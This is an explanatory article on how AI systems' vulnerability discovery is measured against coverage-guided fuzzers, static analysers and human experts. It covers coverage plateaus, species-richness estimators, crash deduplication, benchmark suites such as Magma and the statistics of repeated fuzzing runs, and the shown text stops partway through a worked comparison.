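# How AI vulnerability discovery is measured against fuzzers, static analysis and human experts

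## What is being compared when an AI system is measured against a fuzzer or an expert?

Vulnerability discovery is the search for defects in software that an attacker could use to read private data, take over a machine or knock it offline. Security researchers do this by hand, reading code and trying inputs, and have long used automatic tools as well. In 1988, students in Barton Miller's class at the University of Wisconsin fed random input to Unix programs until they crashed, a technique Miller called fuzzing. Static analysis, the other large family of automatic methods, looks for defects in code without running it. Systems built on large language models are newer. They now report many previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in code that fuzzers had tested for years.

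People compare an AI system's results with the bugs that fuzzers find, the warnings that static analysers produce, or the time that a human expert would need. These comparisons are based on different ideas of what makes a bug hard to find, and they can rank the same bug very differently.

### From bug to exploit

A bug is any defect in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to break a security property, such as the rule that one customer cannot read another's files. Under the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) of the CVE Program, which runs the international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Whether a bug has a security impact depends on how the program is used as well as on its code. A parser crash on malformed input is a nuisance if the parser only reads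 a settings file that the administrator wrote, but it is probably a vulnerability if the parser reads files that strangers upload. CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination centre for security reports, uses a wider definition in *Vulnerability* that covers configuration and design decisions as well as defects. Fuzzers and static analysers mostly look for defects in code, so comparisons with them concern the narrower sense.

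A proof of concept is an input that triggers a bug, such as an image file that crashes a viewer every time. It shows that the bug exists, but not whether an attacker could gain anything from it. An exploit is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. It often needs several, such as one to learn where things sit in memory and another to overwrite them. A count of "findings" can refer to bugs, vulnerabilities, proofs of concept or exploits, and two counts may differ widely just because they refer to different things.

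### One turn of a fuzzer

Most modern fuzzing is coverage-guided, meaning the fuzzer tracks which parts of the program each input executes and uses that information to generate new inputs. AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, made the approach popular. Its community successor, AFL++, and libFuzzer, part of the LLVM compiler project, work similarly.

To fuzz a library that decodes images, someone first writes a harness, a small function that passes an array of bytes to the library, and collects a seed corpus, here a folder of small images. According to the documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a harness has to tolerate any input and should be fast and as predictable as possible. If the library reads several formats, LLVM recommends a separate harness for each. These preparations limit what the fuzzer can test, because it never reaches code that the harness cannot call.

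The fuzzer then starts its cycle by picking a file from its queue and changing it. Some changes are systematic, such as flipping each bit in turn or overwriting a number with −1 or the largest value that fits. Others combine several random edits or join pieces of two files. The harness passes the changed file to the decoder, where instructions added by the compiler record every jump from one block of code to the next and roughly how often it occurred. As Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues explain in *AFL++* (2020), AFL sorts these counts into ranges. A loop that runs six times instead of five stays in the same range, while a loop that runs eight times instead of seven moves to a different one. If the file produced a jump or a range of counts that no earlier file had produced, the fuzzer adds it to the queue to be changed again later. Otherwise it discards the file. Coverage, the amount of code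 that the inputs have executed, grows until the fuzzer saturates and further testing adds almost nothing.

The fuzzer also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the decoder did anything wrong. The simplest oracle is a crash. Sanitizers detect errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. AddressSanitizer, for instance, stops the program when it reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. By default, libFuzzer also treats a run as a failure if it takes more than 1,200 seconds or uses more than 2,048 megabytes of memory. When the oracle detects a failure, the fuzzer saves the file that caused it, so its reports come with a proof of concept as evidence.

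### Reading the code instead

A static analyser works from the program's text, or from a model derived from it. For bugs that involve untrusted data, it traces a path from a source, where outside data enters, to a sink, an operation that does harm if the wrong data reaches it. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, part of a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes SQL injection as such a path: the program reads a parameter, checks it inadequately for dangerous characters, inserts it into a database query and sends the query. An analyser marks the parameter as suspect, carries the mark through every assignment and function call, and issues a warning if marked data reaches the query without passing a check that its rules accept. It needs no input, and it examines code that no test executes as well as code that tests do execute. It gives the user a warning and a line number but no proof of concept,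 and the path it reports may be impossible in practice because two conditions along it contradict each other.

A language-model agent can start from the same text without a fixed list of sources and sinks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines such an agent as a system in which a language model makes the decisions as it plans, calls tools, observes the results and adapts. The agent might open the decoder's source, find a function that copies as many bytes as the file's length field specifies, and hypothesize that nothing checks the length. It searches the function's callers and sees no check, so it writes a script that builds a file with an absurdly large value in that field, runs the decoder with a sanitizer enabled, and reads the output. If the sanitizer reports no error, the agent looks for a check it missed, then tries again or drops the idea.

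Shahriar and colleagues point out that the same model can be part of a system that only makes recommendations to a human operator or one that works alone from start to finish. A bug credited to "the model" may therefore owe much to the tools around it, or to the person who picked the target and threw out the bad leads. The system being compared with a fuzzer may even include one, since an agent can write a harness, start AFL++ and go through the crash files.

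### Reaching, triggering, recognising, exploiting

Any method can fail at four separate stages, and the faulty copy in the image decoder illustrates all four. Suppose the destination can hold 256 bytes, and the decoder performs the copy only for one rare type of block.

To reach the code, a file needs a valid header, perhaps a correct checksum, and a block of the rare type. The decoder rejects or skips anything else long before the faulty line. Reaching that line does not always trigger the fault. A file with a length field of 100 executes the line without doing damage, and the coverage report will show the line as tested. Once triggered, the fault still has to be detected. Writing one byte past the end may change nothing visible, and without a sanitizer the run ends normally. Finally, to exploit the fault, an attacker has to control what the extra bytes overwrite and get past the operating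 system's defences.

Fuzzers struggle most with reaching the vulnerable code, and they can recognise only the bugs their oracle detects. If a web shop lets one customer open another's invoice, no memory error occurs, so a fuzzer that watches for crashes won't report the flaw. A static analyser doesn't run the code, so reaching and triggering don't apply, and its results depend almost entirely on whether its rules recognise the pattern. Agents and human experts can work on all four stages, but their failures are less regular. They skip a function, misread a condition, or believe in a bug that a quick test would have ruled out. Fuzzers also normally stop at the crash, so AI systems that write exploits have to be compared with people or specialised exploit-writing tools.

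### A fault behind four bytes

How much a comparison depends on the chosen rival becomes clear from a very small program. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) gives this fragment of C:

```
void foo(int x) {
  if (x == 0xbabdcafe)
    bug();
}
```

The input supplies the four-byte value `x`, and the program reaches the fault only if `x` equals one particular constant. Real programs contain many such constants, which programmers call magic bytes; many file formats use them to mark a header. Four bytes can take 2^32 values, so a mutator that fills them at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion per try. *Full-speed Fuzzing* (2018) calls this way of generating inputs "blind". A guess with three of the four bytes right takes the same branch as a guess with none right, so neither reaches new code and the fuzzer discards both.

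Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the four bytes sit somewhere in a 1,000-byte file and the fuzzer picks a position at random on each run, at 5,000 runs a second. The expected wait is then 2^32 × 1,000 ÷ 5,000 seconds, or about 27 years on one processor core.

LAF-Intel, a set of compiler passes that Fioraldi and colleagues built into AFL++, splits the comparison so that the program checks one byte at a time. Each match opens a new branch, which counts as new coverage, so the fuzzer keeps the file and builds on it. It now needs 256 + 256 + 256 + 256 guesses on average, instead of the blind fuzzer's 256 × 256 × 256 × 256. With 1,000 positions to choose from, that is about a million runs, or three and a half minutes, if the fuzzer always continues from its newest file.

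*REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) takes a more direct approach, based on the observation that parts of the input often turn up unchanged, or nearly so, in the values that a program compares. The fuzzer makes one extra run in which it records the two sides of every comparison. In the paper's example, the input begins with "TestSeed" and the program checks for "MAGICHDR". The fuzzer records the comparison between the two strings, finds "TestSeed" in the input, and replaces it with "MAGICHDR". Before this run, it randomizes as many input bytes as it can without changing the path through the program, so that a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The length of the constant hardly matters. AFL++ includes a version of this method called CmpLog.

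Two heavier techniques are taint analysis, which follows each input byte through the program, and symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for a value that passes the test. Wiebing, Rooijakkers and Tesink (2022), in *Improving AFL++ CmpLog*, describe taint analysis as accurate but slow, and symbolic execution as prone to being overwhelmed by the number of possible paths in a large program.

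An expert or an agent that reads the source can see the constant and write the bytes `fe ca bd ba` directly into the file, lowest byte first, as most processors store them. A fuzzer's user can get much the same effect by adding the constant to a dictionary, a list of useful strings that both AFL and libFuzzer accept.

An AI system has a *discovery advantage* over a rival method if it finds bugs that the rival would miss even with a far larger budget. It offers a *cheaper search* if the rival would find the same bugs but need more money or time. The agent that copied the constant seems to have a discovery advantage over the blind fuzzer running on one core for one day, since even a hundred times that budget gives the fuzzer only about a one per cent chance of success. Ten thousand times the budget would probably be enough, though, so anyone who claims a discovery advantage should say how much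 larger a budget they have in mind. If the constant is eight bytes long, no realistic budget is enough. Against a fuzzer with comparison feedback, the agent has no discovery advantage for either length, because both methods get through in minutes. That leaves only their costs to compare, and the fuzzer may well be cheaper, because running a large model over source code is not free.

The fuzzer's name alone does not show which case applies, because useful features may be switched off. AFL++'s comparison-splitting passes are off by default, according to its *README.laf-intel.md*, and the user has to enable them before compiling the target. libFuzzer records comparisons by default but leaves off an option that rewards partial matches, which LLVM warns can make fuzzing up to twice as slow and the corpus several times larger. Switching everything on does not guarantee the strongest fuzzer either.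 CmpLog works through every recorded comparison and, for each, every input byte it might correspond to, as Wiebing and colleagues explain, so on some programs it can use up time that would be better spent on plain mutation. A fair rediscovery test has to give the fuzzer a suitable harness, decent seeds and sensible settings, and then check whether it finds the bug that the AI system found.

Comparison feedback helps only where a comparison reveals the value the program expects. Checksums are harder because the right value changes with every mutation, so Aschermann and colleagues remove the check during fuzzing and repair the file afterwards. Comparison feedback can't help with the invoice bug in the web shop, because no comparison blocks the fuzzer there. More runs don't help either, because the oracle doesn't detect the bug. A claim of discovery advantage is better supported for a bug of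 that kind, at least until somebody writes an oracle for the rule that customers see only their own invoices.

### What each yardstick claims to measure

People compare AI systems with fuzzers to see whether the AI can find bugs that inexpensive, automatic execution can't. A new bug in a program that has been fuzzed for years suggests that more tries would not have been enough, but a fuzzer with a different setting might have found it, as in the four-byte example.

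Static analysis is a baseline for how well a system recognises defects in code. The usual measures are precision, the share of reports that are real bugs, and recall, the share of real bugs that the method reports. The magic constant doesn't stop a static analyser, which can examine the body of `bug()` without satisfying the comparison that comes before it. Whether the analyser issues a warning depends on its rules for the code in that body.

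Expert time measures how difficult a task is, and does not supply a rival list of bugs. Someone measures or estimates how long a skilled person would take over each task, and the AI system's score depends on the length of the tasks it can complete. The aim is to estimate how much skilled labour the system could do. By this measure the four-byte fault counts for almost nothing, because an expert with the source open needs only a few minutes to find a bug that would hold up a blind fuzzer for decades. Conversely, a crash that depends on an odd combination of ordinary field values can take an expert days of reading, while a fuzzer with good seeds may find it in an afternoon.

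## What does it show when a fuzzer's coverage stops growing?

People usually call a program "heavily fuzzed" when fuzzers have run on it for a long time and their coverage has stopped growing. If an AI system then finds a bug in the program, it seems to have found something that more fuzzing would not. Whether it has depends on why coverage stopped growing and on what can go wrong in code that a fuzzer has already executed.

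### The coverage curve

A coverage curve plots the number of branches a fuzzer has executed so far against time. It rises steeply, then flattens until it is almost level. In the image decoder from the previous section, nearly every input executes the code that reads the header, so the fuzzer covers that code within moments. A branch that only one input in a million executes takes about a million runs to reach, or a little over three minutes at 5,000 runs a second. A branch that one input in a billion executes takes more than two days. The fuzzer covers the likely branches first, so new branches take longer and longer to reach. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) cites earlier work in which a steady rise in coverage required exponentially more inputs.

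Coverage growth slows early in a run. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 C programs for 23 hours at a time. The fuzzers covered most of the branches they would reach in the full run within the first 15 minutes, partly because they started from seed files that already executed much of each program.

A coverage curve that looks flat is usually still rising, but too slowly to see on the plot. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier seven-day experiment in which coverage kept growing logarithmically and showed no sign of a ceiling.

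### Estimating what is left

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species their traps have missed. In 2018 Marcel Böhme proposed that testers use the ecologists' statistics, in a framework called STADS ("software testing as discovery of species"). Each input corresponds to a trap's catch, and each branch to a species. One input can execute hundreds of branches, just as one catch can include many species.

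The estimates rely on the rarest branches. Write *n* for the number of inputs run so far, *f*₁ for the number of branches that exactly one input has executed (singletons), and *f*₂ for the number that exactly two inputs have executed (doubletons). The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input finds something new is

```
f1 / n
```

This is because at most *f*₁ of the *n* inputs executed a singleton, a branch that no other input executed. An input picked at random from the *n* therefore has at most an *f*₁/*n* chance of having done so, and the next input has roughly the same chance of executing a branch that none of the earlier inputs did.

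A richness estimator goes further and estimates how many branches the fuzzer could reach in total. One of the simplest, Chao1, adds an estimate of the missing branches to the number *S* already seen:

```
S + f1² / (2 × f2)
```

Suppose that every rare branch has the same small expected number of executions, λ. The numbers of branches executed zero times, once and twice are then in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2, so the number never executed equals the square of the number executed once, divided by double the number executed twice. Real branches differ in how rare they are, so the formula tends to underestimate the number never executed. Ecologists therefore treat Chao1 as a lower bound.

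Suppose a fuzzer runs for a day at 5,000 inputs a second, or 432 million inputs in total, and covers 8,000 branches, of which 30 are singletons and 10 are doubletons. Good–Turing estimates the chance that an input discovers a new branch at 30 in 432 million, or about one new branch every 48 minutes. Chao1 estimates that 30² ÷ 20 = 45 branches are missing, so the fuzzer would have covered 99.4 per cent of the 8,045 it can reach. These estimates depend on a few rare events. With five doubletons instead of ten, the estimate of missing branches would double to 90.

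The 45 missing branches do not include code that the harness never calls, because no amount of sampling can reach it. They are also unlikely to include the branch behind the four-byte constant in the previous section. On the figures used there, a blind fuzzer needs about 27 years on average to get through that comparison, so after a day's fuzzing the branch would almost certainly not be counted in either *f*₁ or *f*₂. The Good–Turing estimate would still be correct, since the next random input is unlikely to find anything. But AI agents and attackers who read the source code do not choose inputs at random.

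STADS assumes that the fuzzer draws its inputs independently and that the chance of executing each branch stays the same. Coverage-guided fuzzers break these assumptions by design, because they save an input that reaches new code and then try many variations of it. Shirai and colleagues report that Böhme and others later found that existing estimates considerably understated the remaining risk of bugs in this kind of fuzzing.

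### How reliable are the estimates?

Testing a richness estimator requires a program for which the amount of reachable code is known, and nobody knows that amount for large real programs. Researchers have sometimes treated the coverage at the plateau as the true amount, which assumes what they want to test. Others have used programs small enough to inspect by hand, but these may behave quite differently from large ones.

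Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose two ways around this. They plan to generate 100 artificial C programs, averaging 100,000 lines each, from formal grammars that determine which parts are reachable. They will include some unreachable code so that an estimator can't score well by always counting all the code as reachable. AFL++ will fuzz each program 100 times for at least 24 hours, and the researchers will check whether the true maximum coverage falls within the 90 per cent confidence intervals of 12 estimators.

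The other test uses 32 real programs and can be run without knowing the true figure. Fuzzers run too many inputs for anyone to log each one in full, so researchers usually divide a campaign into intervals, often of 15 minutes, and record only which branches the fuzzer executed in each. The interval then replaces the single input as the sampling unit. Since its length is arbitrary, estimates based on 15-minute and 60-minute intervals should agree.

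The estimate of missing branches can change with the length of the interval, even when the program and the fuzzing stay the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that quarter-hour intervals give 30 singletons and 10 doubletons. Four of the doubletons come from two quarters of the same hour, perhaps because the fuzzer saved a promising file and kept changing it. With hourly intervals, those four become singletons. If three branches that were each seen in three quarters also become doubletons, there are now 34 singletons and 9 doubletons. The estimate then rises from 45 to 64, leaving aside a small correction for the number of intervals.

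Their 2025 paper is a registered report, which sets out an experiment before the researchers carry it out, so it has no results yet on how far estimates move with the interval. The nearest evidence it cites is a 2024 study by Kuznetsov and others, who used the same family of estimators to predict how many artificial faults a test suite could ever detect. The estimates proved unreliable when the sampling unit changed. Liyanage and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a simpler rule may be dependable, which is to stop when there are at least as many doubletons as singletons. The invented campaign has 30 singletons and 10 doubletons, so by that rule it should continue, even though it is 99.4 per cent complete by the Chao1 estimate.

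### Coverage over thousands of sessions

Programs under continuous fuzzing keep changing, unlike those discussed so far. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, fuzzes more than a thousand open-source projects, normally at least once a day. Many claims that a program has had years of fuzzing are based on this service. Shirai and colleagues collected records of about 1.12 million sessions from 878 of its projects.

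The median line coverage of all projects that had reached a given session number rose almost without interruption as the session number increased, with a rank correlation of 0.962 (1 would mean that it never fell). But within individual projects, the correlation between session number and coverage ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, with a median of 0.006. Part of the overall rise may therefore come from the changing mix of projects, since only long-standing members of OSS-Fuzz have thousands of sessions.

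Coverage can even decline. In mbedtls, a cryptography library, the fuzzers executed almost the same number of lines throughout, while the developers kept adding code. The amount of code that no fuzzer had reached therefore grew, and the covered share fell steadily, with a correlation of −0.99.

Bug discoveries slowed but continued even after thousands of sessions. Fuzzing found a bug in 36 per cent of projects during their first session and in 20 per cent during the second. The rate first fell below 5 per cent at session 26 and then settled around a median of 2.19 per cent. Many of the later bugs probably came from recent code changes, which a 2021 study cited by Shirai and colleagues found to be the source of 77 per cent of fuzzing bugs. A project that has been fuzzed for ten years may therefore contain functions that have been fuzzed for only a week.

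Shirai and colleagues also compared coverage before and after each session. Among sessions that found a bug, coverage rose in 51.6 per cent, fell in 27.9 per cent and stayed the same in 20.5 per cent. Among those that found none, it stayed the same in 61 per cent. Rising coverage is therefore a good sign that a fuzzer may find bugs, but coverage did not rise in nearly half of the sessions that found one. These shares are approximate because OSS-Fuzz measures coverage only once a day and the code can change between measurements.

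### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

Böhme and colleagues tested whether coverage tracks bug finding and got two results that seem to conflict. The first was that branches covered and bugs found rose together as campaigns went on, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 across programs. Both numbers can only go up during a campaign, which by itself raises the correlation.

Someone choosing between two fuzzers can't assume that the one with more coverage finds more bugs, even though coverage and bug counts both rise as a fuzzer runs. Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by coverage and by bugs found, and after 23 hours the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.50. For pairs of fuzzers that differed clearly on both measures, coverage and bug counts usually disagreed about which was better on 10 to 20 per cent of programs.

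Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, revised this result in *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026). They suspected that the bug-based ranking was itself unstable, because bugs are rare and a few lucky finds can change the order. They split the test programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. On the 2022 data, the agreement was 0.84 for rankings by coverage and 0.37 for rankings by bugs. Coverage on one half also predicted the bug ranking on the other half better (0.63) than bugs did. On Magma, a collection of programs into which researchers have put 138 known bugs, the agreement was 0.78 for coverage and 0.60 for bugs, and coverage predicted the bug ranking about as well as bugs did.

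Much of the disagreement in 2022 may therefore have been noise, and coverage is a better way to rank fuzzers than it had seemed. But these experiments only compare fuzzers with one another, so they do not show that the code a good fuzzer has covered is free of bugs. Böhme and colleagues point out that a fuzzer can keep finding bugs after its coverage has stopped growing. They cite an experiment in which random testing found more than half of the bugs in the last two-thirds of the campaign, while branch coverage rose only from 90 to 94 per cent.

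A fuzzer's coverage total also depends on the seed files it starts with. Wolff and colleagues tested four fuzzers on one program and found that a run of AFL beat a run of libFuzzer 85 per cent of the time with seeds generated by libFuzzer, but less than 1 per cent of the time with seeds generated by AFL. A likely reason is that seeds made by one fuzzer already cover most of what it can easily find, leaving more for a different fuzzer to add. The organisers of the SBFT 2025 fuzzing competition also note that two fuzzers can in theory reach the same number of edges (jumps between blocks of code) with almost none in common. A plateau therefore applies only to one fuzzer with one harness and one set of seeds, and another fuzzer may still reach much more new code.

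### Bugs in saturated code

The simplest reason a fuzzer misses a bug is that its harness never calls the faulty function. Shirai and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed 61.7 per cent of the obstacles that make coverage level off to the design of the harness. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports 26 new vulnerabilities found after the OSS-Fuzz team had a language model write new harnesses for projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, the encryption library, where it had probably been present for two decades. As far as the team could tell, no existing harness could have found it. In these cases the language model wrote the harness and an ordinary fuzzer produced the crash, so the earlier plateau reflected the limits of the old harnesses rather than of fuzzing.

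A bug can also survive in a function that the harness does call. Google reports that in cJSON, a small library that reads JSON data, a harness written by the model led to a new vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written harness. Google's general explanation is that line coverage does not record every path and state. Lines may behave differently under different flags and settings, and a harness that always uses one setting covers the lines without trying the other settings.

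The best-known example is a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that many browsers and phones use to play video. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found it. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that the code had been "hit five million times by automated testing tools without ever catching the problem". PiunikaWeb (2026) specifies that the count refers to the faulty line and adds that FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for working patches. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the fuller technical account, makes the stronger claim, quoted by PC Gamer, that every fuzzer and every human reviewer had missed the flaw.

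The bug concerns H.264, a common video format in which each frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg's decoder keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, and first fills it with 65,535 to mark the entries as empty. Nothing stops the slice counter from also reaching 65,535. In a frame with 65,536 slices, counted from zero, the last slice has the same number as an empty entry. The decoder then treats empty entries as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

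The faulty line does no harm when a video has a normal number of slices, whether it runs once or five million times. Coverage feedback does not guide a fuzzer towards the dangerous number of slices. AFL's highest range of execution counts starts at 128, so once a loop over the slices has run that often, AFL does not treat 60,000 runs as new coverage. The file would also have to be large, since every slice takes up at least a few bytes, and fuzzers favour small inputs that run quickly.

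Five million executions of the line is not much fuzzing. At 100 runs a second, one processor core reaches that number in about 14 hours, even if each run executes the line only once. Anthropic's phrase also leaves it unclear which tools ran the line and with what settings. The unusual state required to trigger this bug is better evidence that ordinary fuzzing would have kept missing it. Still, a fuzzer with a mutation that copies slices thousands of times, or with a suitable seed file, might have found it.

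Finally, the fault may occur without the oracle detecting it. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, measured how often this happens by planting 141,278 small faults in seven programs, for example by replacing a "less than" with a "greater than or equal to". The best fuzzer, AFL++, ran the code containing 30.9 per cent of the faults but detected only 28.3 per cent of the faults it reached. With AddressSanitizer switched on, it detected 34.2 per cent of them. No method could detect some of the planted faults, because they don't change the program's behaviour, and others change it only on a particular input. But when Görz and colleagues examined undetected faults by hand, they found most could make the program behave differently from the original, though few would have made it crash.

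### What "heavily fuzzed" establishes

A long campaign without crashes puts an upper bound on the chance that a run will fail. After 432 million independent runs without a failure, that chance is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about three in 432 million, or one in 144 million. Bugs that the same harness, seeds and sanitizer could easily expose are probably gone, and another week with the same setup is unlikely to find much. This is reassuring about accidental crashes on similar inputs, but much less so about an attacker, who needs only one input and can construct it deliberately.

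A coverage report is better evidence than hours of fuzzing that a piece of code has been tested. In the most extreme case Google describes, new harnesses raised one project's coverage from 77 lines to 5,434. Before that, even years of fuzzing would have revealed nothing about the code outside those 77 lines.

When an AI system reports a bug in heavily fuzzed code, running its proof of concept through the existing harness with the fuzzer's sanitizer can quickly show why the fuzzer missed it. If the program crashes, the harness and sanitizer were good enough, but the fuzzer never generated such an input. Better seeds, other mutations or more time might have been enough. If the program doesn't crash, the coverage report can help explain why. If the faulty line never ran, the fuzzer needs a new harness before anyone can fairly say that fuzzing failed. If the line did run, either the harness did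 not produce the necessary state or the sanitizer could not detect the error, and more hours with the same setup would probably have made no difference.

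## How are a fuzzer's bugs counted, and how far can the count be trusted?

A day of fuzzing can produce thousands of files that crash a program because of only a handful of bugs. An AI system usually reports bugs one by one, so comparing the two requires turning the fuzzer's crashes into a list of bugs. The comparison also has to account for chance, because the same fuzzer may find different bugs the next time it runs.

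### From crashes to bugs

In the image decoder, any valid file with the rare block and a length field above 256 triggers the same faulty copy operation. A fuzzer that finds one such file soon finds many more, so testers rely on quick rules to remove the duplicates.

AFL compares coverage profiles, the sets of jumps that each run executed. It counts a crash as "unique" if the run executed a jump that no earlier crash had executed, or skipped a jump that every earlier crash had executed. If greyscale and colour images reach the faulty copy through different jumps, AFL reports two unique crashes for one bug.

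A stack hash is a short code computed from the function calls that were active when the program failed, usually only the last three to five. Testers count crashes with the same code as one bug, which can make the count too high or too low. A bug that corrupts memory may make the program fail later, in several functions, so testers count it more than once. If two bugs corrupt the same text and both make a shared printing function fail, testers may count them as one.

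A slower method counts bugs by their fixes. If a file crashes the version of a program just before a patch but not the version with it, the file triggered the bug that the patch fixes. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) used patches to check the two quick rules. They ran AFL and a variant called AFLFast on cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes function names in compiled C++ programs, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs with "unique" coverage profiles. Then they built 812 versions of cxxfilt from its later history and ran every input on every version to see where it stopped crashing. They compiled with sanitizers so that a change that only hid a memory error would not count as a fix, and they split one large update into five separate fixes. About a hundred inputs still crashed the newest version or stopped crashing for no clear reason. Nine patches fixed all the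 others, an average of more than 6,000 "unique" crashes per bug.

Stack hashes did better, with 595 hashes for the nine bugs. But about 16 per cent of the hashes matched more than one bug. One of the nine bugs had only two crashing inputs, and both shared their hashes with other bugs, so a tester who kept one file per hash could easily have missed that bug.

Inflated crash counts also affect which fuzzer seems better. AFLFast produced far more unique crashes than AFL but only slightly more bugs per run, and that small difference could have been due to chance. Klees and colleagues did the full analysis for only one program, so the factor of 6,000 may be very different for others.

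Some of the crashes that fuzzers find can't be reproduced. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) reports that testers can reproduce only about half of them in the median Go project, compared with 98.8 per cent in the median Rust project.

### Programs with a known list of bugs

Duplicates are much less of a problem if the list of bugs exists before the fuzzer starts. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) built a ground-truth suite from seven real programs and libraries by restoring 118 previously fixed bugs to recent versions of the code. Each bug has a small check next to it, called a canary, which records whether a run reached the bug and whether it triggered it.

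The current version of Magma has 127 bugs in nine programs. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports 24-hour campaigns in which three fuzzers together reached 77 of the bugs and triggered 43. AFL++ triggered 40, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. The fuzzers executed the code around 34 more bugs without producing the values needed to trigger them, and did not reach the remaining 50. Without the canaries, the fuzzers might have reported fewer than 43, because some triggered faults cause neither a crash nor a sanitizer error.

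Older suites used artificial bugs, and their results are hard to generalize to real ones. LAVA-M, for instance, consists of four small Unix programs with 2,265 planted bugs, all of them out-of-bounds accesses behind a comparison with a four-byte magic value. A fuzzer with comparison feedback can therefore score very well with that single technique. Wolff and colleagues quote a critique of a fuzzer whose designers had credited its success on LAVA-M to a new search method. According to the critics, most of that success came from the tool's magic-byte feature.

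Magma's bugs are real, but they had all been found before, and Görz and colleagues point out that any such list is biased. If developers used AFL while writing a program, they fixed the bugs that AFL finds easily before the release. Those bugs never reached the list, so AFL looks weaker than it is. The canaries may instead make fuzzers look stronger than they are. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) argues that inserted checks can add information to the program that helps a fuzzer reach the bug. Such a suite also needs upkeep. When Magma's maintainers updated it in 2025, code changes had made 57 of the previous version's 138 bugs impossible to insert without modification.

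The fuzzing competition described in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Liu, Metzman and colleagues, 2023) solved the duplicate problem more simply, by using 15 programs with one known bug each and counting any crash as that bug. The organizers kept ten of the programs secret until the final round so that participants couldn't tune their fuzzers to them. The two best fuzzers each found eight of the 15 bugs in at least half of their runs. All 15 bugs came from the records of OSS-Fuzz, so fuzzing could find every one. A list like this would therefore be poorly suited to showing whether an AI system can find bugs that fuzzers miss.

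### Planting faults everywhere

Mutation analysis plants small faults wherever the code allows, so researchers don't have to choose the bugs. Görz and colleagues used 31 kinds of change, such as deleting the word "unsigned" or adding 16 to a size limit. AFL++ detected 8.8 per cent of the 141,278 faults. With AddressSanitizer it detected 9.1 per cent, a surprisingly small gain given how much the sanitizer improved detection among the faults AFL++ reached. Both results can hold only if AFL++ reached fewer faults with the sanitizer on, about 27 per cent instead of 31, presumably because the sanitizer slows every run.

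The obstacle is processor time. A fuzzer adapts its inputs to the program it is running, so strictly speaking every altered program needs its own campaign. At one day each, 141,278 campaigns would take about 387 processor years for a single fuzzer. Görz and colleagues reduced this to 4.09 years by first removing the faults that any input reaching them would expose, then testing the rest in groups of faults that were unlikely to interfere with one another. That is still about four times as much per fuzzer as a typical experiment on FuzzBench, Google's benchmarking service, which Liu and colleagues put at about ten processor years for ten fuzzers.

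It is debatable whether such simple faults resemble real vulnerabilities. Görz and colleagues could link 71 of 100 recent CVEs to one of their changes, which is some evidence that they do. But earlier studies they cite found that 10 to 23 per cent of planted faults may be undetectable because they do not affect the program's behaviour. The percentage of planted faults a fuzzer finds is therefore more useful for comparing it with another fuzzer than for judging it alone.

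### Ten runs instead of one

Even a correct count describes only one run. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) reports 20 23-hour campaigns of AFL++ on poppler, a PDF library. The number of distinct bug signatures found in each campaign ranged from 1 to 13.

Comparing single runs can also rank two fuzzers in the wrong order. Klees and colleagues tested AFL and AFLFast on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in compiled programs. One run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800, but the medians of 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

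For a particular bug, such as one an AI system has just reported, a natural measure is the time a run takes to trigger it. Some runs end before that happens. Statisticians call these runs censored, because the true time is known only to be longer than the run's time limit. Leaving them out of the average makes weak fuzzers look fast. For example, a fuzzer that triggers the bug after an hour in one run and never in the other nine would have an average time of one hour.

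Suppose that two fuzzers, A and B, each get ten runs of 24 hours with these invented results, where a dash marks a censored run:

| Fuzzer | Hours until the first trigger |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14, 19, –, – |
| B | 4, 9, 13, 17, 20, 22, –, –, –, – |

The median is 9.5 hours for A and 21 hours for B. The median doesn't depend on how long the censored runs would have taken, as long as more than half the runs succeed.

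To measure the size of the difference, pair every run of A with every run of B, which makes 100 pairs. A is faster in 68 of them and B in 24. In the remaining eight, neither run triggers the bug, and each fuzzer gets half a point. A's score is

```
(68 + 8/2) / 100 = 0.72
```

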